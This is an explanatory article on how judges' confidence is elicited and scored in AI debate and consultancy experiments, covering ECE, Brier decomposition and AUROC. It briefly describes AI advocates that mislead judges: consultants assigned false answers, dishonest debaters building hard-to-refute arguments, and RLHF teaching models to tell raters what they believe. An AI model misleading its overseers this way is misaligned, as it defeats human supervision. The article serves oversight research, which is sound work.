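# Judge Confidence and Calibration in Debate and Consultancy Experiments

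## The experiments and how judges state their confidence

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people or weaker AI models can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The need comes from how developers train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and developers fit a second model to predict those scores, then train the first model to earn high predicted scores. If people cannot tell a true answer from a false one that reads well, this procedure trains the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

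Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one remedy in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either system decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. The proposal assumes that getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one. If that holds, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth, and the judge can reach answers that he or she could not have found alone.

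*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one advocate arguing for one answer. The advocates and judges were human, and the judges stated their confidence in their choices as a probability. They were right more often after debates than after consultancies, and their confidence was also closer to their accuracy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported both findings with language models as the advocates.

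### What the advocates know and the judge does not

An experimenter cannot score answers that nobody can check, so researchers pick questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, created this disadvantage through information asymmetry, letting the advocates but not the judge read a source text.

Both groups took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and used only those about old science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment average about 27,700 characters. The plots are invented, so general knowledge is almost no help, and before hearing any argument judges gave probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. The questions are also hard, since most readers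 who had 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, though every reader with unlimited time got them right. Each question has four options, and the experimenters kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers most often called the best distractor.

Even so, some of the marked answers are disputable. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the stories, whether the marked answer was correct, and estimated from their ratings that judges could reach about 92.5% accuracy at best. They add that the true ceiling may be higher, since a debater who disagrees with the answer key can often guess it. If the estimate is right, a judge who reports 99% confidence every time will be overconfident, however good the debates are.

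Hiding the text leaves judges with little to go on except the transcript, which they could otherwise disregard in favor of their own knowledge. In two earlier experiments on QuALITY, both from 2022, judges had 90 seconds with the passage, and short debates did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned as much from skimming as from the arguments, and so gave the arguments little attention. Khan and colleagues also tried settings without a hidden text. When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten standard benchmarks, debate beat the model's best unaided result on only one of them. Giving a weaker judge, Claude 2, the arguments of two GPT-4 debaters did not help it either.

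Because judges can't see the story, an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a different plot. Both groups therefore let advocates quote the story and had software mark the genuine quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program checks whether each quotation matches the text exactly, ignoring case and punctuation, and judges are told to trust only the quotations that match.

Future AI systems may have an advantage over their supervisors in reasoning or persuasion rather than in access to a text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing from the judges. They had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before lay people and models that score lower on general benchmarks. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment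 of Controversial Claims*, gave their AI advocates reference sources on COVID-19 and recruited judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had judges read debates in which two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story the judges had not read. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick.

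### A debate and a consultancy, round by round

In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the judge reads the question and the two answers and enters starting probabilities. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater may write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 may be quotation, so a full round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story. The software shows the speeches only once both are in, because the debater with the false answer often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal who that is. On each turn the judge can ask questions or explain remaining doubts. The judge then enters new probabilities, which the debaters can see, and either continues or stops. The probabilities entered when the judge stops are the verdict.

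A consultancy runs like a debate but with only one advocate. The judge and consultant alternate until the judge chooses to stop. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation, so that the judge has as much to read per round as in a debate.

Khan and colleagues replaced the human advocates with language models and fixed the length at three rounds. Debaters got at most 150 words per argument and consultants 300, which limited every transcript to 900 words. They ran each protocol in a static and an interactive version. In the interactive versions, the human judge questioned the models between rounds. In static debate, the judge only read the finished transcript. Consultancy depends on questions, so in the static version GPT-4-Turbo asked them and the human judge read the result afterwards. Comparing the versions separates the effect of an opponent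 from the effect of the judge's own questions. Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate.

Rahman and colleagues also used three rounds, with a turn for the judge in each. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words. Liu and colleagues used six speeches, in which each side set the scene, made its accusation, and then rebutted the other's. Their judges could not interrupt, and the design had no consultancy for comparison.

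### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant an answer to defend, with even odds. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both ran each question twice, once for each answer. The consultant therefore argues for the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

Michael and colleagues have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time because they use consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF. In both, a non-expert faces a single better-informed source that may not be reliable. Training on approval may indirectly teach a model to mislead its raters, for instance by agreeing with whatever they seem to believe, and the consultancy experiment deliberately builds in misleading behaviour. The even split also gives the judge the same starting point as in a debate, where one of two answers is right and nothing in the set-up indicates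 which. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this is harsher than ordinary use, since an assistant trained on human feedback may well be right more than half the time.

When a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, the consultant's support for answer A is no evidence for A. A judge who understands this should stay at 50% until something in the arguments, the quotations or the consultant's replies justifies moving. In open consultancy and open debate, the advocate picks its own answer, so if the advocate is usually right, its choice is already a reason to lean that way. Confidence figures from assigned and open designs are therefore not directly comparable.

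### Calibration, and why oversight researchers want it

A judge is calibrated when stated confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a judge answers ten questions and says "80% sure" each time. If eight answers are right, the judge is calibrated at that level. The judge looks overconfident if only six are right, and underconfident if all ten are right. But ten questions are too few to be certain, because a perfectly calibrated judge would get six or fewer right about one time in eight by chance.

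Michael and colleagues want calibrated judges because they expect debate to fail sometimes. On some questions, the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge to follow. Researchers ran into a similar problem in 2020, when people debated counterintuitive physics problems. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many pieces, and both debaters could know that it contained a mistake without either being able to say where. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their own debates, but they ask judges for probabilities partly as a precaution against it. If a judge who can't follow the arguments reports 50%, whoever relies on the verdict knows to set the question aside or check it another way. If the judge reports 95% instead, the judge is presenting a guess as knowledge.

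So debate could remain useful even where it cannot settle a question, provided that judges recognize when they can't tell which answer is right. In the original proposal, a judge may treat a claim as established when the opponent has failed to refute it, but a judge who refuses to decide without positive proof gives up that inference. The requirement that judges recognize their own uncertainty is also demanding. A supervisor will act on the most confident judgments, and Michael and colleagues found that judges in every condition were overconfident when they reported between 90% and 100% confidence.

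### What each study asked for

The researchers asked for confidence in quite different ways, and the differences limit what anyone can conclude from the answers.

| Study | Judges | Report | When | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Probabilities for the two answers, under a logarithmic score with a charge of 0.05 per extra round | Before the first speech and on every turn | Calibration over the whole range |
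| Khan and colleagues | People | 5% to 95%, so 55% to 95% for the chosen answer | After three rounds | Calibration inside those limits |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Probabilities the model gives to the tokens for A and B | After the same transcripts | Calibration of the model's output, which need not be a considered opinion |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | True or false, with a 0–100 rating | Before and after | Change within a judge; calibration only if the rating is a probability |
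| Carro and colleagues | People and language models | Choice of statement, with a 0–100 rating | Before and after | As for Rahman and colleagues |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Verdict, with a seven-point rating | Once, after reading | Whether surer judges are more often right |

Only the format of Michael and colleagues comes with a scoring rule that makes the honest number the best one to give. The judge's score is

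S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Certainty in the right answer at the first opportunity would score 0, and everything else is negative. Leaving the round charge aside, three possible reports work out like this:

| Report for the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
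|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 |

A judge who raises their reported confidence from 70% to 95% gains 0.44 if the answer is right and loses about 2.6 if it is wrong, so the higher report improves the expected score only when the real chance of being right is above roughly 85%. A judge who privately believes 70% can expect a score of −0.88 by reporting 70% and −1.35 by reporting 95%. For this judge, reporting 95% is worse than reporting 50%. A report of 100% for the wrong answer scores minus infinity.

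Michael and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The amount a judge expects to lose by misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real belief and the reported one. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The round charge doesn't affect the proof because it is the same whatever number the judge enters. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when reporting the real belief is the only way to get the best expected score.

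Because of the same logarithm, a confident mistake does more harm than a hesitant one. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. If a judge who can't tell which answer is right reports 50%, both debaters score −1. If the judge gives 95% to the false answer, the dishonest debater scores −0.07 and the honest one −4.32. Michael and colleagues hope that developers will one day train AI debaters on the verdicts of such judges. With this kind of reward, the 95% verdict would strongly encourage the models to lie, while the 50% verdict would give them no incentive either way.

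It is unclear how much the score mattered to the judges, who received the same hourly pay whatever they scored and competed for a place on a leaderboard of average scores. Ranking judges by their average is a slightly different incentive from rewarding the average itself, since a judge near the bottom might gain places by gambling. The screen showed judges the score they would get under either outcome with their current probabilities, and they learned the correct answer after each session, which gave them a chance to correct their habits.

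### Who decides when to stop

Judges lose 0.05 points per round because, without a penalty, the advocates could go on quoting until the judge had read the whole story, which would defeat the purpose. If a judge reports confidence honestly, the expected score is the negative of the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits, so another round is worthwhile when the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits. The expected score is −0.47 at 90% confidence and −0.40 at 92%, so even a gain of two percentage points offsets the penalty. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with that case in mind, assuming that judges would continue until they were very sure of their answer or sure that more rounds would not help.

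The formula did not work as intended. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. Michael and colleagues suspect that their formula left out the effort of reading another round.

Judges choose when to end a session, and this affects their final confidence reports. It would make no difference for an ideal reasoner, whose 90% reports are correct 90% of the time whenever the session ends. But a judge whose confidence rises too far after each good speech tends to stop right after a rise, before the reply can lower it again. That judge's final reports will look more overconfident than the same judge's reports at a fixed point. The amount of argument before the final report also differs between protocols, since human debates lasted 2.7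 rounds on average and human consultancies 4.0.

Michael and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by drawing their calibration curves from the probabilities judges reported at every turn, which also gave them more data at each confidence level. But the curves then include early reports near 50%, and a judge who has heard almost nothing about two evenly matched answers can easily be calibrated by reporting about 50%.

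Khan and colleagues chose a fixed length partly because of the premature endings. They considered three rounds the minimum for a real exchange, since a debater can criticise the opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third. Every judge therefore reports confidence at the same point. However, an undecided judge cannot ask for another round, and 7 of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the pilot phase said that more than three rounds would be useful. One more exchange might have removed some of the doubt in these final reports.

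### Scales with a ceiling, ratings and token probabilities

Khan and colleagues gave their human judges a confidence scale that ran from 55% to 95%. Judges who are certain and judges who are merely confident both end up at 95%, so the scale cannot capture the extreme overconfidence that would worry a supervisor most. It can also make judges look underconfident. If they are right 99% of the time when they choose 95%, they will appear underconfident by four points, although they may have meant 99%. A judge with no idea has to claim at least 55% confidence in the answer chosen.

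Rahman and colleagues treat the ratings from 0 to 100 as percentages when they plot calibration curves and compute scores. But their judges had already chosen between true and false. If the rating is the probability that the choice is right, anything below 50 makes no sense, because the judge should have chosen the other answer. Judges evidently did give ratings below 50, as Rahman and colleagues have a category of "low" initial confidence that runs from 0 to 40. Carro and colleagues label the ends of their scale "not at all confident" and "extremely confident". A person who is not at all confident in a choice between two statements presumably means that the probability of being right is 50%.

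The ratings alone don't determine which reading of the scale is correct, and the choice can change the finding. Suppose judges rate their confidence at 70 and are right 70% of the time. If the rating is a probability, they are perfectly calibrated. If 0 means a coin toss and 100 means certainty, a rating of 70 corresponds to 85%, and the same judges are overconfident by 15 points. Judges who say 20 and are right 60% of the time are underconfident by 40 points on the first reading and perfectly calibrated on the second.

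The before-and-after design lets researchers compare the same judge's confidence before and after the debate. Whatever 60 means to a particular judge, a move from 60 to 80 means that the judge has become surer, and researchers can check whether such moves go towards the right answer. To measure calibration, they have to pool judges, especially in the experiments of Carro and colleagues, where each participant judged only one debate. Some participants may have been far too sure and others far too unsure, and the pooled curve would show their average.

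Liu and colleagues had participants choose a culprit and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. The ratings had no probabilities attached, so one can check whether people who chose 6 were right more often than people who chose 3, but not whether a 6 was too high. Participants earned an extra $0.50 for picking the true culprit, whatever their confidence rating, so they had no financial incentive to rate their confidence carefully.

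A language-model judge's confidence can be measured without asking for it. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Khan and colleagues prompted GPT-4-Turbo to answer with only A or B, then converted the log probabilities of those two tokens into probabilities that sum to one. This gives a fine-grained measure of confidence, but factors unrelated to the arguments also affect it. When Khan and colleagues swapped the positions of the two answers, the model sometimes reversed its verdict and still assigned more than 98% probability to its choice. They expected better-calibrated probabilities from GPT-4-Base, the version without the later training as an assistant, but it was so biased towards the first position that it always predicted A.

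The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, as Carro and colleagues did with the same 0–100 scale that they gave to people. Model and human answers can then be compared on one scale, but it is unclear in both cases what a 0 means.

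## How calibration is scored, and how accuracy enters the score

Researchers compare the probabilities judges report with what turned out to be true. When a judge chooses between two answers and states a confidence between 50% and 100% in the choice, each judgment gives a stated confidence c and an outcome y, which is 1 if the judge chose the right answer and 0 if not. Researchers summarise these pairs in several ways that measure different things. The Brier score, one of the most common summaries, can improve when judges become more accurate even if their calibration gets worse.

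### Calibration curves and ECE

To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort the judgments into bins by confidence, such as 50–60%, 60–70% and so on up to 90–100%. For each bin they plot average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident judge's below it, and an underconfident judge's above it. If a judge makes 20 judgments in the top bin with an average confidence of 96%, and 17 of them (85%) are right, the point lies 11 percentage points below the diagonal.

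Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. If bin k holds n_k of the N judgments, with average confidence c_k and a share a_k of right answers, then

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |c_k − a_k|.

Suppose the judge above made 80 more judgments in other bins and was off by 5 points in each of those bins. The ECE is then 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.06. Michael and colleagues computed ECE this way, with bins ten points wide.

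The absolute value removes the direction of the error. A judge who is ten points overconfident everywhere and one who is ten points underconfident everywhere both have an ECE of 0.10, but only the overconfident judge would lead a supervisor to accept answers that need checking. Researchers can find the direction from the curve, or by fitting a smooth curve to the judgments. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits a smooth curve with two parameters. The first measures whether reports lie too close to 0 and 1, and the second measures whether they are too high or too low throughout.

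ECE also depends on the bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a wide bin. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that when the sample is large enough for chance not to matter, binning can reduce the apparent error but never increase it. Suppose a judge is always right when reporting 90% and right nine times in ten when reporting 100%, and makes both reports equally often. If both reports fall in the top bin, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero even though every report is ten points off. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but each would hold fewer judgments, so its accuracy would be less certain.

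### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)².

In the Brier score, a report of 95% contributes 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25 whether the answers are right or wrong. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that the Brier score is strictly proper, like the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues gave their judges, though it limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

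To see where accuracy comes in, take all the judgments that a judge made at one level of confidence c, and let a be the share that were right. The right answers contribute (1 − c)² each and the wrong ones c² each, so the average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The term (c − a)² is the squared calibration error, which is zero if the judge is calibrated at that confidence level. The term a(1 − a) depends only on accuracy. It is 0.25 when the judge is right half the time and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

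Averaging over all levels of confidence produces a split into three parts. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives it in binned form and credits it to Allan Murphy's work of 1973. With A for the judge's overall accuracy,

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − A)² + A(1 − A).

Statisticians call the first sum reliability, although a high value means poor calibration. The sum after the minus sign is resolution. It is large when accuracy at high confidence differs greatly from accuracy at low confidence, and zero when the judge is equally accurate at every confidence level. The last term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses the same split in terms of variance: A(1 − A) is the variance of the outcomes, and resolution is the part of that variance that the reports account for. The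 binned formula is exact if all the reports in each bin are the same, and approximate otherwise.

For example, a judge might report 95% confidence on half of the questions and be right on 95% of them, and report 65% on the other half and be right on 65% of them. This judge's overall accuracy is 80%. Reliability is zero because confidence matches accuracy at both levels. Resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225 because accuracy at each level is 15 points from the average. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the Brier score is 0 − 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1375.

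### Why a Brier gap is not a calibration gap

Two judges always say they are 80% sure. One is right 88% of the time and the other 78% of the time. Neither ever varies the report, so resolution is zero for both, and the remaining parts are easy to compute:

| | Judge who is right 88% of the time | Judge who is right 78% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 8 points | 2 points |
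| Reliability (squared gap) | 0.0064 | 0.0004 |
| Accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | 0.1056 | 0.1716 |
| Brier score | 0.112 | 0.172 |

The more accurate judge has a much lower Brier score despite being worse calibrated. Greater accuracy lowers this judge's score by 0.066, while poorer calibration raises it by only 0.006. Because the calibration errors are squared, moderate ones have very little effect on the score compared with differences in accuracy.

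Hoessly found the same reversal in simulations of medical prediction models. One model predicted osteoporosis, which 7% of people in the underlying health survey had, and Hoessly set every prediction ten percentage points too high. The other predicted whether people smoked, which 26% did, and gave each person's true probability. The biased osteoporosis model had a median Brier score of 0.064, against 0.168 for the smoking model. Hoessly concludes that Brier scores are comparable only within the same population, and lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration as a common misconception.

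The uncertainty term of the Brier score can differ between debate and consultancy even when judges answer the same questions under both protocols. If the reported number is confidence in the judge's own choice, the event being predicted is "the judge is right", which is more common under the protocol with higher accuracy. Researchers could instead score the probability that the judge gives to answer A. With two answers, this leaves the Brier score unchanged, and if A is correct half the time, the uncertainty term is 0.25 for every protocol. Accuracy still affects the score through the resolution term, because a judge who picks the right answer more often gives probabilities that differ more between questions where A is correct and questions where it is not.

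Published comparisons nevertheless treat a lower Brier score as better calibration. The caption to Khan and colleagues' calibration plot describes lower Brier scores for debate as "indicating better calibration". Rahman and colleagues infer better calibration from a Brier score of 0.231 for debate against 0.335 for consultancy, although accuracy was also higher under debate, at 70.1% against 60.0%. Outside debate research, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also takes lower Brier scores to mean that a model is well calibrated.

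A lower Brier score on a common set of questions means that the judges' probabilities were closer to the truth overall, which matters to anyone who has to act on them. To show whether the improvement came from better verdicts, better self-assessment or both, researchers have to report the parts of the score separately. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer, before and after practising with a classifier that was right 94% of the time. Accuracy rose by three or four points however the classifier's output was displayed, but only the group that saw its original, cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with reliability falling from 0.063 to 0.041.

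### The flat-report judge as a benchmark

A simple way to take the accuracy term out of a Brier comparison is to ask how an imaginary judge would have scored with the same verdicts and a constant report. The flat-report judge has the same accuracy A as the real judge and always states A as the confidence. This judge is perfectly calibrated and has no resolution, so the Brier score is exactly A(1 − A). Subtracting it from the real judge's score leaves reliability minus resolution:

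Brier − A(1 − A) = reliability − resolution.

If the result is negative, the judge's confidence varied informatively enough to outweigh any miscalibration. If it is positive, the judge would have scored better by reporting one well-chosen number every time. For the two judges who always say 80%, the differences are +0.0064 at 88% accuracy and +0.0004 at 78%, so the better-calibrated judge now ranks higher. The judge who reports either 95% or 65% scores 0.0225 better than the judge who always gives the same report.

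Forecasters have long used a similar benchmark. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes the Brier skill score, which normalises a system's Brier score by that of a naive system. It classes both scores as joint measures of calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones.

The flat-report judge has an advantage over real judges, because A is known only after the experimenter has marked all the answers. A real judge who matches this benchmark has therefore done reasonably well, and scoring slightly worse can be bad luck. When Hoessly simulated 300 outcomes at a time and used the true probability of each as the prediction, these ideal forecasts still scored worse than the flat report in 2% to 6% of samples, depending on how the true probabilities varied. If the true probabilities are all close together, even an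 ideal forecaster can score only slightly better than the flat report.

Accuracy can still affect a calibration score after the A(1 − A) term is removed. Suppose judges report 90% confidence after every argument, good or bad. If they are right 75% of the time in consultancies and 85% of the time in debates, they are better calibrated in debates, even though their reports are the same. Their overconfidence falls from 15 points to 5, and their ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

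### Why a perfectly calibrated judge has an ECE above zero

With 20 judgments at 75% confidence, a perfectly calibrated judge can easily get 13 or 17 right instead of 15, which appears as a ten-point gap. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out across bins. *V-ECE* (2026) traces the problem to using the same data twice, first to estimate the accuracy in each bin and then to measure how far confidence is from that estimate.

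The mathematics of coin tossing gives the size of the effect. Let X be the number of right answers among n judgments in a bin where the true accuracy is p. *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift* (2026) restates Abraham de Moivre's exact formula for the average distance between X and its expected value np, and derives the leading term, √(2np(1 − p)/π). Dividing by n turns a number of answers into a share:

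expected gap in a bin ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)).

Michael and colleagues computed ECE from the final judgments of 96 human consultancies and 154 human debates. With ten-point bins between 50% and 100% there are five bins. If the judgments fill them equally, each holds 96/5 = 19.2 judgments for consultancy and 154/5 = 30.8 for debate. Setting p at the middle of each bin gives the following gaps for judges who are perfectly calibrated:

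| Bin | p | √(p(1 − p)) | Expected gap, n = 19.2 | Expected gap, n = 30.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.55 | 0.497 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| 60–70% | 0.65 | 0.477 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| 70–80% | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.062 |
| 80–90% | 0.85 | 0.357 | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| 90–100% | 0.95 | 0.218 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Average (expected ECE) | | | 0.072 | 0.057 |

So perfectly calibrated judges would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 in the consultancies and 0.06 in the debates. The approximation works well in bins of this size. For 19 judgments at 95%, where it should be least accurate, it gives 0.040, and de Moivre's exact formula gives 0.038.

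The assumption that the bins hold equal numbers of judgments matters more. If 60% of the judgments fall in the top bin and 10% in each of the others, the expected values drop to about 0.06 and 0.05, because most judgments are then in a large bin, where accuracy varies little by chance. The calculation also treats judgments as independent, although the same people judged many sessions.

These values are large compared with the scores that Michael and colleagues reported, 0.17 for consultancy and 0.11 for debate. The difference in sample size alone would make consultancy's ECE about 0.015 higher, a quarter of the observed gap of 0.06. But subtracting the expected values from the reported scores would be wrong. When judges are truly 20 points overconfident in a bin, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured gap between confidence and accuracy as to widen it, so it adds almost nothing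 on average. The upward bias is greatest where confidence and accuracy nearly agree, which makes badly calibrated judges look closer to good ones than they are.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested the standard estimate of calibration error on models whose true error they knew, and showed that it is biased. They simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, each time with 200 predictions and 15 bins of equal width, and the estimate was consistently well above the true value of zero. They found the bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) cites a simulation in which, with little data, a perfectly calibrated model had a higher estimated calibration error than a mediocre one.

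Using more bins increases the bias. For a version of ECE that squares the gaps, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected score is roughly proportional to the number of bins divided by the number of judgments. For the absolute version used above, using ten bins instead of five would raise the expected score for 96 judgments from 0.07 to about 0.10. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that if researchers keep narrowing the bins as they collect more data, ECE can reach a "noise floor" above zero that no sample size removes.

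Accuracy also affects the bias. Chance gaps are smaller for more accurate judges because p(1 − p) shrinks as p rises above one half. For 96 judgments in a single bin, the expected gap is 0.040 if the true accuracy is 60% and 0.024 if it is 90%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the same tendency for squared ECE, where higher accuracy generally reduces the bias once a model is right more than half the time. A protocol that makes judges more accurate can therefore lower their ECE slightly even if they were perfectly calibrated all along.

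Roelofs and colleagues found less bias in estimates of calibration error when each bin holds an equal number of judgments than when each covers an equal range of confidence. They also recommend a debiased estimator, which estimates the contribution of chance in each bin and subtracts it. But Siegert (2013) noted in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* that bias-corrected estimates of reliability and resolution vary more from sample to sample. Binned estimates of these two parts of the Brier score need correction because chance differences between bins inflate both. The total score needs none because it is computed without bins, and the two errors cancel when the parts are combined.

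### Selective accuracy and AUROC

A supervisor may care more about which verdicts to check than about whether judgments made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Selective accuracy helps with that choice. It is the accuracy of the judgments that remain after researchers discard those below a confidence threshold, and coverage is the share that remain. In an example from static debate by Khan and colleagues, a threshold of 75% kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Repeating this at every threshold produces a curve of selective accuracy against coverage.

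At full coverage, the accuracy-coverage curve starts at the judge's overall accuracy, so a more accurate protocol tends to have the higher curve even if its judges are no better at recognising their mistakes. If judges are right 88% of the time under one protocol and 78% under another, and their confidence is uninformative under both, the curves are flat lines ten percentage points apart. The rise of each curve above its starting point shows what confidence adds. Discarding judgments below 75% confidence may leave very different shares of the questions under two protocols, so a fair comparison holds coverage equal.

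AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers compute the shares of right and wrong answers that pass each confidence threshold, plot one share against the other, and measure the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness.

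The earlier judge reports 95% on half of the questions and 65% on the rest, with matching accuracy. This judge reports 95% on 59% of the right answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer therefore has a higher report than a randomly chosen wrong one 52% of the time and the same report 43% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.52 + 0.43/2, or about 0.73.

Psychologists also use AUROC to study metacognition, people's ability to recognise when their own thinking has succeeded. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, review it as an alternative to correlating confidence with correctness, because response biases can distort the correlation. *Measuring metacognitive performance* points out that AUROC does not depend on whether a person generally prefers high or low ratings, since only the order of the ratings counts. This makes it attractive for the 0–100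 and seven-point ratings in some of the debate experiments, where the meaning of a given number is unclear. Pooling ratings from people who use the scale differently would still distort the ranking.

Accuracy also affects AUROC, as *HMeta-d* notes. One reason is that clear evidence makes people right more often and makes their confidence better match whether they are right. If debate gives judges clearer evidence than consultancy does, their AUROC may be higher in debate even if they are no better at assessing their own uncertainty. *HMeta-d* addresses this by fitting a model to the confidence ratings and estimating how well they track correctness relative to the person's performance on the task.

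### Calibrated and useless

A judge who ignores every argument, picks an answer by tossing a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on questions with two answers, because the judge is right half the time, but the verdicts are worthless. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar confidence estimator, which reported the average chance of success for every answer. It had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

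Their simulation also included an estimator whose confidence depended on how hard each question was but not on the answer it was supposed to assess. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator could help a supervisor decide which questions deserve a second look, but it could not help a judge choose between two answers to the same question, which is the judge's whole task in a debate.

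Judges in experiments can behave much like the always-50% judge. Michael and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies in which AI models were the advocates. Of the resulting four conditions, the AI debates had the lowest ECE when the researchers counted the reports from every turn. They attribute this to the many reports between 50% and 60%. The average judge of those debates would have scored higher on their logarithmic score, which includes the penalty for extra rounds, by reporting 50% at the start and stopping there.

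The four hypothetical judges below show how the measures can differ. The last two are equally good at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and differ only in the confidence they report.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier minus flat report | AUROC | Accuracy of the surer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses and always reports 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
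| Always reports 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Reports 95% or 65%, right 95% or 65% of the time | 80% | 0 | 0.1375 | −0.0225 | 0.73 | 95% |
| Reports 75% or 55%, right 95% or 65% of the time | 80% | 0.15 | 0.1625 | +0.0025 | 0.73 | 95% |

If a judge always reports the same confidence, the "surer half" of the judge's verdicts can only be a random half. The supervisor can use accuracy to estimate how often a verdict will be right, the calibration curve to decide whether to take a stated 75% literally, and AUROC to see how well confidence picks out the verdicts that most need checking. The judge who reports 75% or 55% does badly only on the calibration curve, which is the easiest failure to correct. After marking enough of this judge's answers, a researcher can read "75%" as 95% and "55%" as 65%. Relabelling cannot help the judge who always reports 80%, because those reports do not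 separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones. The correction requires questions with known answers, and it carries over to questions that nobody can check only if each stated confidence corresponds to the same accuracy there.

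## Why one advocate can inflate confidence and an opponent can lower it

A convincing case is good evidence for an answer only if a false case would usually have been less convincing. A judge who hears one advocate has to guess how convincing a false case would have sounded, but a judge who also hears an opponent can watch someone try to refute the case.

### What a rational judge should say

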